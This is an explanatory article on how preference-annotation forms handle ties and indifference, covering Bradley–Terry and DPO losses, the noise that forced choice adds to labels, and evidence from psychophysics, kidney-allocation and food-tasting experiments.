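# Ties and Indifference in Human Preference Annotation

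## What a preference label records and what a tie can mean

Preference annotation is a way to collect human judgments of AI output. A rater reads a prompt and two responses, then says which response is better. Developers use these answers to train language models to give responses people prefer, and to rank finished models. The method is most useful when no program can check the output, such as when judging whether a story is engaging.

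Raters often find that neither response is better. Some annotation forms let them record a tie, and some also offer "both bad" for pairs in which neither response is acceptable. Other forms impose a forced choice by offering only the two decisive votes, one for each response. In an influential early experiment, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's comparisons of short video clips. Those people had a "tie" button and a "can't tell" button. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) point out in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that conventional datasets for language models have neither option.

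### From the rater's screen to the training label

In one example from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preference pairs from the AI company Anthropic, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The dataset lists the first as chosen and the second as rejected. The training record contains only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, so it would be the same whether the rater saw a clear difference or had no preference and just picked one.

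Some datasets combine several ratings into one label. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 response pairs released by NVIDIA. Three to five raters judged each pair on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to +3 (response 2 is much better), where −1 and +1 meant slightly better and 0 was not an option. Raters could instead mark both responses as invalid, and the team dropped every pair that any rater had marked this way. For each remaining pair, it kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than 2 points. The label was the average of the three ratings, rounded to the nearest whole number.

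Suppose three raters compare the two running replies through this process. None of them can answer "tie", so one gives −1 and two give +1. The average is 0.33, which rounds to 0, and the label becomes A = B even though every rater named a winner. Wang and colleagues publish such pairs but leave them out of reward model training. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes raters who are all indifferent and answer "tie" from raters who disagree because they favour opposite responses. The averaged label does not show this difference. In one of the paper's examples of disagreement, the request is for five blue cocktails, and one rater prefers the response that goes straight to the ingredients while another prefers the one with a cheerful introduction.

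### Why the standard model has no place for a tie

Developers use such labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Getting from wins and losses to scores requires an assumption about how they relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

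P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning, because 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

The reward margin is the difference between the scores that a trained model gives to the two responses, here chosen minus rejected. Training looks for scores under which the recorded winners were likely to win. For each pair it lowers this loss:

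loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = log(1 + exp(−margin))

The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.13 at a margin of 2. It keeps falling as the margin grows, so training pushes the two scores in every labelled pair apart, even where the rater barely had a preference. These effects can cancel out across a dataset. Another team trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, and Liu and colleagues report that the margin for the running replies averaged 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across the ten models. At that average margin, the formula gives the "chosen" reply a 50.07% chance of winning.

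Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model itself can supply the scores. A response scores high if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the language model from before this training. With p for the probability under the model in training and p₀ for the probability under the reference model,

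margin = β × [log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))]

The DPO loss is again log(1 + exp(−margin)), averaged over the pairs. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. If β = 0.1 and the model has doubled the reference's probability for the chosen response and halved it for the rejected one, the margin is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that the chosen response is preferred.

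None of these formulas allows a tie, because the chance that A wins and the chance that B wins always add up to 1. When the scores are equal, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 50–50 split of wins, and under it a hundred raters cannot all answer "tie". An analyst can still enter their answers as fifty wins for each side, but the data then look the same as if half the raters strongly preferred A and half strongly preferred B. Flanigan and Si (2026) prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that a wider family of models also reduces indecision to noise between decisive answers. Statisticians proposed versions that give ties their own probability as early as 1967. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) built two of them into DPO in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* and tested them on ties derived from automatic scores.

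A preference label also doesn't record absolute quality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change any predicted comparison. A pair of excellent responses and a pair of useless ones can therefore receive the same label.

### Five situations behind "no preference"

A rater who declines to name a winner may be in any of these situations:

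- The rater perceives no difference. Two responses give the same recipe, and one says "chop" where the other says "cut".
- The rater sees the difference and values both responses equally. One suggests a Thai dinner and the other an Italian one, and either would do.
- Both responses are unacceptable. Two summaries of a news article each contain invented facts.
- Each response is better in a different respect, and the rater cannot rank them. One answer about a medicine is complete but frightening, the other is kind but omits a side effect.
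- The rater is unable to judge. Both responses are programs in a language that the rater does not read.

When ties come from the limits of perception, A may not tie with C even if A ties with B and B ties with C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates this with 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so every neighbouring pair ties, yet the first and last cups taste plainly different. A designer who collects several responses per prompt should therefore not infer a missing tie from the other ties.

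A tie can also be a mistake. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, separates correct ties on equivalent answers from "resolution loss", a tie on a pair where human raters agree that one response is better. Human raters can make the same mistake, for instance when they hurry and miss an error that a specialist would catch.

Annotation forms often combine several of these situations in one answer. Christiano and colleagues told raters who were watching a simulated pendulum to expect "a lot of ties where the pendulum has fallen", and to expect "can't tell" where it had left the screen. Their tie button therefore covered pairs in which both attempts had failed and pairs in which both had succeeded, and a separate button covered pairs that raters could not judge. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) uses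 "Tie" only for equally good responses and has a fourth answer, "Both bad / cannot judge". A high count for the fourth answer could result from poor responses or from items that raters could not assess, and the count alone is not enough to tell which. Of these answers, only "both bad" implies a standard of acceptability that a response can fail regardless of what it is compared with.

### Indifference and indecision

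Indifference means that the rater has compared the two responses and judged them equal, whereas indecision means that the rater has reached no judgment. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), on an admissions platform, makes a similar distinction, treating indifference as information and incomparability as a lack of information. Flanigan and Si illustrate the two states with a runaway trolley. Someone who must choose between sparing an old sandwich and sparing a plastic bag has hardly any reason either way, while someone who must choose between their mother and 1,000 strangers has overwhelming reasons on both sides. Both people may answer "no preference".

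People can be indifferent between options even when their choice affects what they receive. Economists treat a person as indifferent if they do not mind which option they get, or whether chance picks it. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) used this idea in an experiment where 138 participants chose from menus of gift-card bundles, each worth £20, and could tick more than one bundle. Each participant received a reward from one randomly drawn menu. Anyone who had ticked everything on that menu got a random bundle from it, so a person with a favourite risked missing it by ticking everything. On menus of two, participants still ticked both 16% of the time. Of the 100 participants whose choices came close to a consistent ranking, 83% were indifferent between at least two bundles.

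But accepting a random pick does not prove indifference. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, for 15 pairs. One group of 60 had to choose a patient. Another group of 62 could also choose to let a coin flip decide. The first group cast 751 of its 900 votes, or 83%, for the more popular patient in each pair. The group with the coin option cast 581 votes for the more popular patient, 74 for the other and 275 for the coin.

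If the coin votes had come from indifferent people, counting each as half a vote for each patient should have reproduced the forced-choice result. Counting them this way gives the popular patient 77%, and discarding them gives 89%. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both interpretations (p < 0.01). Assuming that the two groups were otherwise alike, about 70% of the coin votes would have gone to the popular patient under forced choice. Many of these people leaned one way but still declined to decide. Choosing who gets a kidney is more serious than choosing the better chatbot reply, so the size of the gap may not be the same for chatbot comparisons, but a designer cannot assume that "no preference" means an even split.

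Philosophers have a test for whether two options are equally good or just hard to rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains it with a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one. If the chooser still cannot say which is better, the original two were not equally good. A researcher can apply the test to a tied pair of responses by correcting a visible flaw in one and asking the rater to compare them again. An indifferent rater should now pick the corrected response, but a rater torn between completeness and kindness may well still be unable to choose.

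A tie that remains after A is improved is only weak evidence of a conflict between values, because it has other possible explanations. Some philosophers hold that options which resist ranking do have a ranking, but the chooser doesn't know it. Others attribute the difficulty to the vagueness of the word "better". It's also possible that B was already better than A by an amount too small to notice, in which case the improved A may still be too close to B for the annotator to tell which is better.

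### The choices a designer faces

Raters don't always choose the tie option for a near-tie pair, one whose difference in quality is too small for them to detect reliably. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point form with "about the same" in the middle. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they took the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" votes were so inconsistent that the study used only the "much better" votes to test models.

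On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' responses, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models, rising to 21.1% where the two models were close in strength. This suggests that ties carry information about quality, but the annotation process can also affect the tie rate. In the NVIDIA data, the multilingual labels cluster around A = B, while the labels for general, science and coding prompts cluster around clear preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because a different vendor supplied the multilingual raters or because the multilingual prompts were easier.

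Researchers must then decide what to do with tied pairs in training. Christiano and colleagues kept them, giving each side a target of 0.5, but left out pairs marked "can't tell". Discarding ties is common with DPO. Chen and colleagues cite the developers of Meta's Llama 3, who discarded pairs with similar responses.

Evaluation needs its own rule for counting ties. If a model wins 50 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 20, its win rate is 62.5% when the analyst drops the ties and 60% when each tie counts as half a win for each side.

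## How forced choice adds noise to preference labels

A rater who has no preference and sees only two buttons has to guess. Suppose a company collects 1,000 preference pairs by forced choice. On 300 of them, the near-tie pairs, raters can't tell which response is better and choose at random. On the other 700, the clear pairs, each rater picks the better response 90% of the time. These figures are invented, and a designer can substitute their own.

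### What guessing does to agreement and accuracy

Two raters agree on a clear pair when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. On a near-tie pair they agree half the time. Over the whole dataset,

agreement = 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.724

or 72%. A manager who assumed that every pair had a detectable winner would work back from that figure to an accuracy of 83% per rater. In fact the raters are right 90% of the time wherever they can see a difference, so retraining them because of the 72% would be a mistake.

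Guesses also limit how well a reward model can score on these labels. A perfect model, one that always gives the better response the higher score, matches 90% of the labels on clear pairs and 50% on near-tie pairs:

matched labels = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

A reward model that matches 76% of held-out labels is therefore two points short of perfect here, although it looks much worse. Other shares of near-tie pairs give these results:

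| Near-tie pairs | Two raters agree | A perfect reward model matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 90% |
| 10% | 79% | 86% |
| 30% | 72% | 78% |
| 50% | 66% | 70% |

Adding raters reduces errors on clear pairs but not on near-ties. With three raters per pair, the majority is right on 97% of clear pairs but only 50% of near-tie pairs. Even with unlimited raters, a perfect model would match only 85% of the majority labels. Keeping only unanimous pairs would still leave some guesses, because three random guesses agree a quarter of the time. The unanimous set would contain 75 near-tie pairs and 511 clear pairs, so about one in eight of its labels would be a guess.

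Real agreement can be much lower than in this example. MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. A five-point scale leaves more room for disagreement than a choice between two options, so this figure doesn't mean that the experts were guessing, even though two people choosing at random between two options would disagree about as often.

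Annotators also disagree for reasons other than near ties. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted disagreements in human-labelled datasets into ten categories and found that most came from causes such as vague tasks and response style. A tie button won't resolve those disagreements.

### Guesses that lean one way

Fair guesses add randomness without pushing the trained model in any particular direction. Over many near-tie pairs, half the labels name A and half name B, so the average loss at a given margin is

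½ × [log(1 + exp(−margin)) + log(1 + exp(margin))]

When annotators must choose between two equally good responses and guess at random, their guesses tend to cancel out in training. The average logistic loss over these guesses is 0.81 when the model scores one response 1 point above the other. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the margin is 0, which is the right margin for equally good responses. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) add ties with randomly chosen winners to weaken a model's reliance on spurious features, such as length, that predict the label without making a response better. They create these ties with a program that alters superficial features of a response, without human raters.

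This result depends on raters guessing without bias. Liu and colleagues assume this when they model ordinary datasets as ones whose raters split ties at random. Actual raters may have habits, such as choosing the response that looks like more work. Suppose they choose the longer response in 70% of ties. Of the 300 near-tie pairs, 210 would then have labels favouring the longer response and 90 the shorter. The Bradley–Terry margin for a 70% win rate is log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85, so a reward model that fits these pairs well gives the longer response an advantage of 0.85. Collecting more such pairs makes this estimate more precise but doesn't reduce it.

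The usual checks miss this problem, and may even reward it:

- Two raters with the same habit agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of near-tie pairs. Overall agreement rises from 72% to 75%, although the labels have become worse.
- A reward model that picks the better response on clear pairs and the longer one on near-tie pairs matches 84% of the labels. A model that ignores length matches only 78%, so a developer who chooses between them by held-out accuracy will choose the one with the length bias.

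At the start of DPO training, the model is identical to the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every pair has the same weight. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) explains that, from the first training step, the model learns any average difference in a spurious feature between chosen and rejected responses. If the longer response in each near-tie pair has 100 extra words and annotators choose it 70% of the time, the chosen responses are 40 words longer on average, whereas 50/50 guesses would produce no average difference.

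Moya and colleagues describe a second way a model can learn to favor longer responses, which a better annotation form would not prevent. If good responses in the training data also tend to be longer, the model can learn this from perfectly accurate labels. Enlarging the dataset does not reduce either problem. *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*, a post on the forum LessWrong about related work, gives an example in which neural networks were trained by DPO and then tested on data that reversed the spurious correlations of the training data. Accuracy stayed at around 25% whether the networks had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000.

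According to the post, asking raters to look harder at near-tie pairs to avoid guessing can backfire. Surface features are most likely to sway a judge when the real difference is small, so the longer or more flattering response may win, and training on these labels would then strengthen the bias toward such responses.

Some evidence suggests that human inconsistency leans in one direction, though it comes from ratings of single items. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same content more than once. One had scored a greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes, meaning answers people give because they were asked, not because they have an opinion. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent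 half of the annotators rated content 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. If inconsistency were symmetric noise around a shared opinion, the two averages should have been close. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether excluding them would improve a reward model, and harm ratings can't show how people break ties between two responses.

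### What a 50–50 vote can hide

A designer who already has forced-choice data may want to identify which votes were guesses. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous votes alone are not enough for this, however many there are.

Their model considers one pair at a time. On any occasion a rater's underlying reaction is "A", "B" or "neither", where "neither" covers ties, refusals and every other failure to pick a winner. For each rater, let m be the chance of reacting "A" minus the chance of reacting "B". A rater who always favours A has m = 1, and one who always favours B has m = −1. A rater who is indifferent has m = 0, and so does one who wavers evenly between A and B. Three quantities then describe the whole group:

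- μ is the average of m across raters, or the group's overall lean.
- τ is the variance of m across raters, which measures lasting disagreement between them.
- α is the average chance of "neither".

Forced choice turns each "neither" into a vote, and the model assumes that a fair coin decides it. Half of those votes go to A and half to B, so they do not change the difference between the two sides, and

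P(vote for A) = (1 + μ) / 2

Neither τ nor α appears in the formula. A large number of votes therefore reveals μ and nothing else. Saravanan and colleagues also work out exactly which values of τ and α remain possible:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

A 50–50 vote (μ = 0) has three extreme explanations, and mixtures of them are possible. Under random noise (τ = 0, α = 0), every rater has a reaction each time, but it is as likely to be "A" as "B". Under a lasting split (τ = 1, α = 0), half the raters always favour A and half always favour B. Under universal indifference (τ = 0, α = 1), nobody favours either.

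An uneven vote is just as ambiguous. If A gets 70% of the votes, μ is 0.4. Every rater might lean toward A and pick it 70% of the time. Or 70% of raters might always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, which gives τ = 0.84. Or 40% might always prefer A while the other 60% are indifferent and, forced to guess, pick A half the time.

The right response depends on which explanation holds. If the votes are randomly noisy, the remedy is to average over more of them. If annotators have a lasting split, models may need to adapt to different users. If everyone is indifferent, the pair has no winner to learn. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test that uses only forced votes to distinguish two such explanations must be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

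Two changes to the collection process solve the problem within the model. One is to show some raters the same pair twice. Write Y = +1 for a vote for A and Y = −1 for a vote for B. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the same rater's two votes, then

τ = average of (Y₁ × Y₂) − μ²

A simpler version uses rates of disagreement:

disagreement between different raters − disagreement of raters with themselves = τ / 2

For example, if different raters disagree 40% of the time and individual raters contradict themselves 25% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.30.

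The other change is to let raters abstain. The share who abstain is α, and the share who pick A minus the share who pick B is still μ. In the three extreme cases a designer would see the following:

| Explanation of the 50–50 vote | Raters who change their vote on a repeat | Raters who abstain when they can |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 50% | 0% |
| Lasting split | 0% | 0% |
| Universal indifference | 50% | 100% |

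A designer who wants to distinguish noise, indifference and lasting disagreement among annotators needs to collect repeated labels and also let annotators abstain. With repeated labels alone, the designer can't tell noise from indifference. Allowing abstentions without repeating labels leaves noise indistinguishable from lasting disagreement.

Under the paper's guarantee, estimating α for a single pair to within 0.1 with 95% confidence requires 185 answers to that pair. The disagreement and abstention formulas also hold on average across pairs, so a designer can instead spread repeats and abstentions over a sample of the dataset and estimate how much lasting disagreement and indifference it contains overall. This doesn't identify which pairs have lasting disagreement and which have indifference.

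All the tests in the paper use synthetic data. Saravanan and colleagues generated three types of pairs, one with little lasting disagreement or indifference, one with high τ and one with high α, and gave all three the same forced votes. A rule that used only those votes sorted the pairs about as well as chance. Repeats made it possible to recognise the high-τ pairs, and abstentions made it possible to recognise the high-α pairs, but only a rule that used both sorted all three types reliably. Because the data came from the model's own assumptions, the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how real raters behave.

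Those assumptions may fail in practice. If everybody is indifferent but 70% of guesses go to the longer response, the forced votes look the same as a real preference with μ = 0.4. Repeating the question would not reveal that raters are guessing if they always break ties the same way, or if they remember their earlier guess and repeat it. Abstentions are also a less reliable sign of indifference than α suggests, since many of the people who chose the coin flip in the kidney experiment by McElfresh and colleagues seem to have leaned toward one patient.

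### Experiments with people

The most direct test of a "not sure" option comes from *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods* (Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues, 2023), which asked 254 crowdworkers to pick which of two images had more dots. They saw each pair for five seconds. One image had 300 dots and the other had between 302 and 340. Each person answered 40 questions by forced choice and 40 with a "not sure" option, in random order. The questions had right answers, which most comparisons of AI responses don't, so the researchers could measure accuracy directly.

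After excluding 19 unreliable participants, the team had 9,332 answers from each form. Under forced choice, 72% were correct. With the extra option, 65% were correct, 25% were wrong and 10% were "not sure". Counting each "not sure" as half correct gives 70%, slightly below the forced-choice figure, which suggests that some of the forced guesses carried information. Still, Jenadeleh and colleagues found that curves fitted to the "not sure" data matched the answers and the true dot counts better. One likely reason is that half credits do not vary at random. If 100 indifferent raters each flip a coin, the number who pick A is usually between 40 and 60, whereas splitting their 100 "not sure" answers always gives 50.

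Participants still guessed often when they could answer "not sure". When the images differed by only two dots, they chose that option 14% of the time. In the other 86% of cases they named a winner, and they were right in 52.5% of those, barely better than chance. A form with a tie button can therefore still collect many guesses from people who don't realise, or won't admit, that they are guessing. The option also lowered participants' median rating of mental demand only slightly, from 77.5 to 75 on a 100-point scale, and overall workload did not change significantly.

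No published experiment appears to have done the same for AI responses, by giving comparable human raters the same pairs with and without a tie option and then training a model on each set of labels. Dots are a poor substitute in that the right choice depends only on which image has more of them, whereas one response can be better than another in some ways and worse in others.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, varied the annotation format on real AI responses but did not test forced choice. They took 720 pairs from Anthropic's public data and recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course. Each annotator judged the same material in two formats at different times, rating single responses from 1 to 5 in one and comparing two responses with the options "A", "B" or "None" in the other. Two people judged every pair.

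In the comparison format, 20% of answers were "None". The two annotators gave the same answer on 59% of pairs and named opposite winners on 19%. On the remaining 22%, one named a winner and the other answered "None". Preferences derived from the single ratings matched between annotators on 54% of pairs. Agreement corrected for chance was nearly equal (0.38, against 0.40 for direct comparisons), so the direct comparison was no more reliable overall.

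The format did affect which pairs caused disagreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a pair ambiguous if the two annotators' scores differed by at least 3 points. The overlap between the ambiguous pairs in the two formats was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correlation between the sizes of the disagreements was 0.2. Individual annotators were also inconsistent across formats, as their ratings and comparisons gave the same result in 60% of cases and opposite winners in 12%. A designer who removes "ambiguous" pairs after a pilot study may therefore be removing pairs that were hard to judge only in the pilot's format.

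These figures also show why raw agreement is a bad way to choose between forms. If the annotators had been unable to answer "None" and had flipped fair coins instead, they would have agreed on about 65% of pairs rather than 59%. The increase would come entirely from having fewer possible answers, because people guessing between two buttons often match by chance.

### What noisy labels do to the trained model

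Forced choice produces more labeling errors on near-tie pairs than on clear ones, but many methods for training on noisy labels assume that every label has the same chance of being wrong. In the 1,000-pair example, labels are wrong 10% of the time on clear pairs and 50% of the time on near-tie pairs, if the very slightly better response counts as correct, for an average of 22%. A method that assumed a 22% error rate for every label would rely too little on the labels for clear pairs and too much on the guesses for near-tie pairs.

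Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the error rate vary from pair to pair. If p is the chance that the recorded winner is truly preferred and ε is the chance that something flipped the label, then

P(recorded label) = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

With ε = 0.5, the result is 0.5 whatever p is, so the label contains no information. FA-DPO estimates ε for every pair during training from the lengths of the two responses, the probabilities the model assigns to them, and their reward margin. A pair with an estimated ε of 0.5 has no effect on the model, while a pair with a higher ε may push the model toward the recorded loser. In principle, this lets a developer remove the effect of guesses without any "tie" answers from raters.

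Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated flips. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from an AI model's scores, and measured how often the trained model favoured the better response on clean test pairs:

| Labels flipped on purpose | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 61.8% | 58.6% | 55.4% | 51.9% |
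| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% |

The fall from 68% to 52% is a poor measure of the harm forced choice does. Before flipping any labels, the team removed pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, so the experiment mostly reversed clear preferences, which does more harm than guessing between near-equals. The flips also followed a formula based on features of the pair, which FA-DPO could learn and use to undo them, whereas the most a method can do with a fair guess is ignore it. The 0% column is closer to what a designer with near-tie pairs faces, because there the team kept the small-difference pairs in the training data and flipped nothing. FA-DPO still did better by about 5 points. Some of that gain may come from discounting near-ties, but the experiment doesn't separate near-ties from other label errors.

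Other researchers have put tied pairs into the training data. Chen and colleagues found that standard DPO got worse at translation and summarization when they added tied pairs as if each had a winner, while versions of DPO that include a tie probability did not. *PLC-DPO* (2026) replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose two responses had exactly equal scores. Its method, which can treat a label as a tie, increased its lead over ordinary DPO trained on the same data as the share of ties rose. At 30% it scored 68.5, against 51.6 for RE-PO, another method designed for noisy labels. Both studies used automatic scores to decide which pairs were ties, so neither shows how a human rater would have labelled them.

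*When Labelers Stay Silent* (ICML 2026) reports that even standard benchmarks contain many pairs whose difference in quality is too small for the labeler to detect. It proposes letting labelers mark ties, sorting the tied pairs into "Both-Good" and "Both-Bad", and using training objectives that account for ties. With this method, labels from small AI models produced better-aligned models than forced-choice labels from large language models or human experts. The paper concludes that accounting for the differences a labeler can't detect matters more than using a more capable labeler.

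That comparison changes who labels the pairs, whether they can answer "tie", and how training uses the answers. It is good evidence that cheap labels with ties can beat expensive labels without them, but it doesn't show how much the human experts' labels would have improved if the experts could also have answered "tie".

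## How people behave when a tie option is offered

People who feel that they are guessing often know more than they realise, and a tie option can lose that information. This is the best reason to make them choose. If people answered "tie" only when they had nothing to report, the option would remove guesses from the labels without losing any information.

### Guesses that beat chance

Peirce and Jastrow used themselves as subjects in *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885). An adapted post-office scale pressed on the subject's fingertip. An operator either added a small weight and then removed it, or removed it and then put it back, and the subject had to say which had happened. Shuffled playing cards set the order, so someone who felt no difference would have answered correctly about half the time.

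The subject also marked his confidence in each answer from 0 to 3. A 0 meant that he had no preference for either answer, and it seemed "nonsensical to answer at all". He would presumably have pressed a tie button on these trials. Yet Peirce was right on 62% of his 706 zeros, and Jastrow was right on 70% of his 1,123. Jastrow later worked with smaller differences and marked 0 on 1,560 of 1,675 trials. He was still right on 67% of those.

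We can calculate from the published counts how much evidence would have been lost with a tie button. The strength of the evidence is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers, divided by the square root of the number of votes. Higher values are stronger evidence for the right answer, and pure guessing rarely gives a value above 2.

| Subject and added weight | Trials marked 0 | Evidence when every vote counts | Evidence when zeros become ties and the analyst drops them |
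|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce, 15–60 grams | 63% | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| Jastrow, 15–60 grams | 57% | 24.1 | 21.6 |
| Jastrow, 5–20 grams | 93% | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Dropping the zeros makes little difference with the heavier weights, and even helps slightly in Peirce's case because his zeros were mostly noise. With the lighter weights, dropping them cuts the evidence almost in half, and an experimenter would need about 3.6 times as many trials to compensate. A tie option therefore discards the most information when the differences are small, which is also when people use it most.

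More recent experiments produced similar results. If the "not sure" option changed nothing else in the dot-comparison experiment by Jenadeleh and colleagues, roughly 70% of the "not sure" answers would have been right under forced choice. The coin-flip votes in the kidney experiment by McElfresh and colleagues also hid a lean toward the more popular patient.

A faint impression is harder to trust when people compare AI responses than it was in Peirce and Jastrow's experiment. They could feel only the pressure on a finger, so any lean in their guesses came from the pressure they were trying to judge. A rater who leans slightly toward one response may have noticed that it is better, or may just be drawn to the longer one.

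### Different people, different tie thresholds

A tie threshold is the smallest perceived difference at which a rater stops answering "tie". Jastrow's threshold seems to have changed when he switched to the lighter weights. His confidence fell sharply, although his judgement had improved. Peirce and Jastrow attributed this to his no longer having the feeling of a large difference fresh in his memory. If raters of AI responses react the same way, they will call a near-tie pair a tie more often in a batch of other near-ties than in a mixed batch.

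Early researchers in psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, usually let people say they were undecided. Gustav Fechner counted each such answer as half right and half wrong. The undecided option later fell out of use. In *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) argue for bringing it back.

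In their model, a person who compares two stimuli perceives a difference D, which is the second minus the first. D varies randomly around its average, d, with a variance of 2. Each person also has two personal boundaries, δ₁ and δ₂. They pick the first stimulus if D is below δ₁, pick the second if D is above δ₂, and are undecided in between. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

P(undecided) = Φ((δ₂ − d) / √2) − Φ((δ₁ − d) / √2)

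Suppose two people perceive the same pair in the same way, with d = 1 in favour of the second stimulus, but have different boundaries:

| Boundaries | Picks first | Undecided | Picks second |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 14% | 22% | 64% |
| −2 and 2 | 2% | 74% | 24% |

One rater can choose a tie more than three times as often as another, even when both perceive the same thing. A difference in tie rates between two raters or vendors is therefore weak evidence that they saw different responses or had different tastes.

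The boundaries don't have to be symmetric. Someone with boundaries at −0.5 and 2 needs a much larger difference to pick the second stimulus than to pick the first. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana found such biases in people who compared the contrast of two images, and the biases differed in size and direction from person to person. A tie option doesn't remove a rater's preference for the response on the left.

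In the model, an undecided person who is forced to choose guesses according to a personal habit. If the person with wide boundaries guesses each stimulus equally often, they pick the second in 61% of all trials. If they pick the first in 80% of their guesses, they pick the second in only 39% of all trials, although it seems stronger to them on average. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana simulated 2,000 sets of boundaries and other characteristics. With the same number of trials, they estimated these characteristics more accurately from answers that included "undecided" than from forced answers.

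Those simulations assume that guesses contain no information, but Peirce and Jastrow's results contradict this. If the person with wide boundaries could guess from a faint impression of which stimulus was stronger, they would pick the second stimulus 76% of the time. The value of forced choice depends largely on which of these two ways of guessing is closer to what people actually do.

Real data also show that forced answers can hide a perceptual effect. Two people compared the lengths of vertical and horizontal lines, once by forced choice and once with the option to be undecided. Orientation is known to change how long a line looks. The model fitted the forced answers almost equally well with or without this effect, because biased guessing could explain the same pattern. But it fitted the three-option answers very badly unless it included the effect.

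### Preferences between identical samples

Food companies have long had to decide whether to let tasters say "no preference". A standard from ASTM, an organisation that publishes test methods, allows both approaches but requires a different analysis when the option is offered.

Researchers study how people use a tie option by serving tasters two samples of the same product without telling them the samples are identical. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, did this with potato chips, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies. Most tasters reported a preference, although they could have answered "no preference".

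Compusense's *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (2015) compared three kinds of test built around identical samples. The products were potato chips with different amounts of salt and fruit drinks with 7% or 8% sugar. In the results Compusense presented on a poster (2018), fewer than 30% of consumers chose "no preference" in any kind of test. Both consumers who could tell the products apart and those who couldn't used the option. Even people who were consistent within one kind of test gave inconsistent answers across kinds.

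One explanation is that people who are given two samples and asked which is better may assume there is a difference. Kim and colleagues reported slightly fewer false preferences when people rated how much they liked each sample instead of comparing the two. A six-point scale produced the fewest, but they attributed this to the scale having fewer categories, which makes equal ratings more likely.

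Given these results, a 25% tie rate on a pair of responses does not show that the other 75% of raters have a preference. If the tie rate for two identical samples is also 25%, the result is what one would expect if nobody had a preference. *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2003), a study of more than 2,000 consumers, therefore proposes using the answers to identical pairs as the baseline for a significance test.

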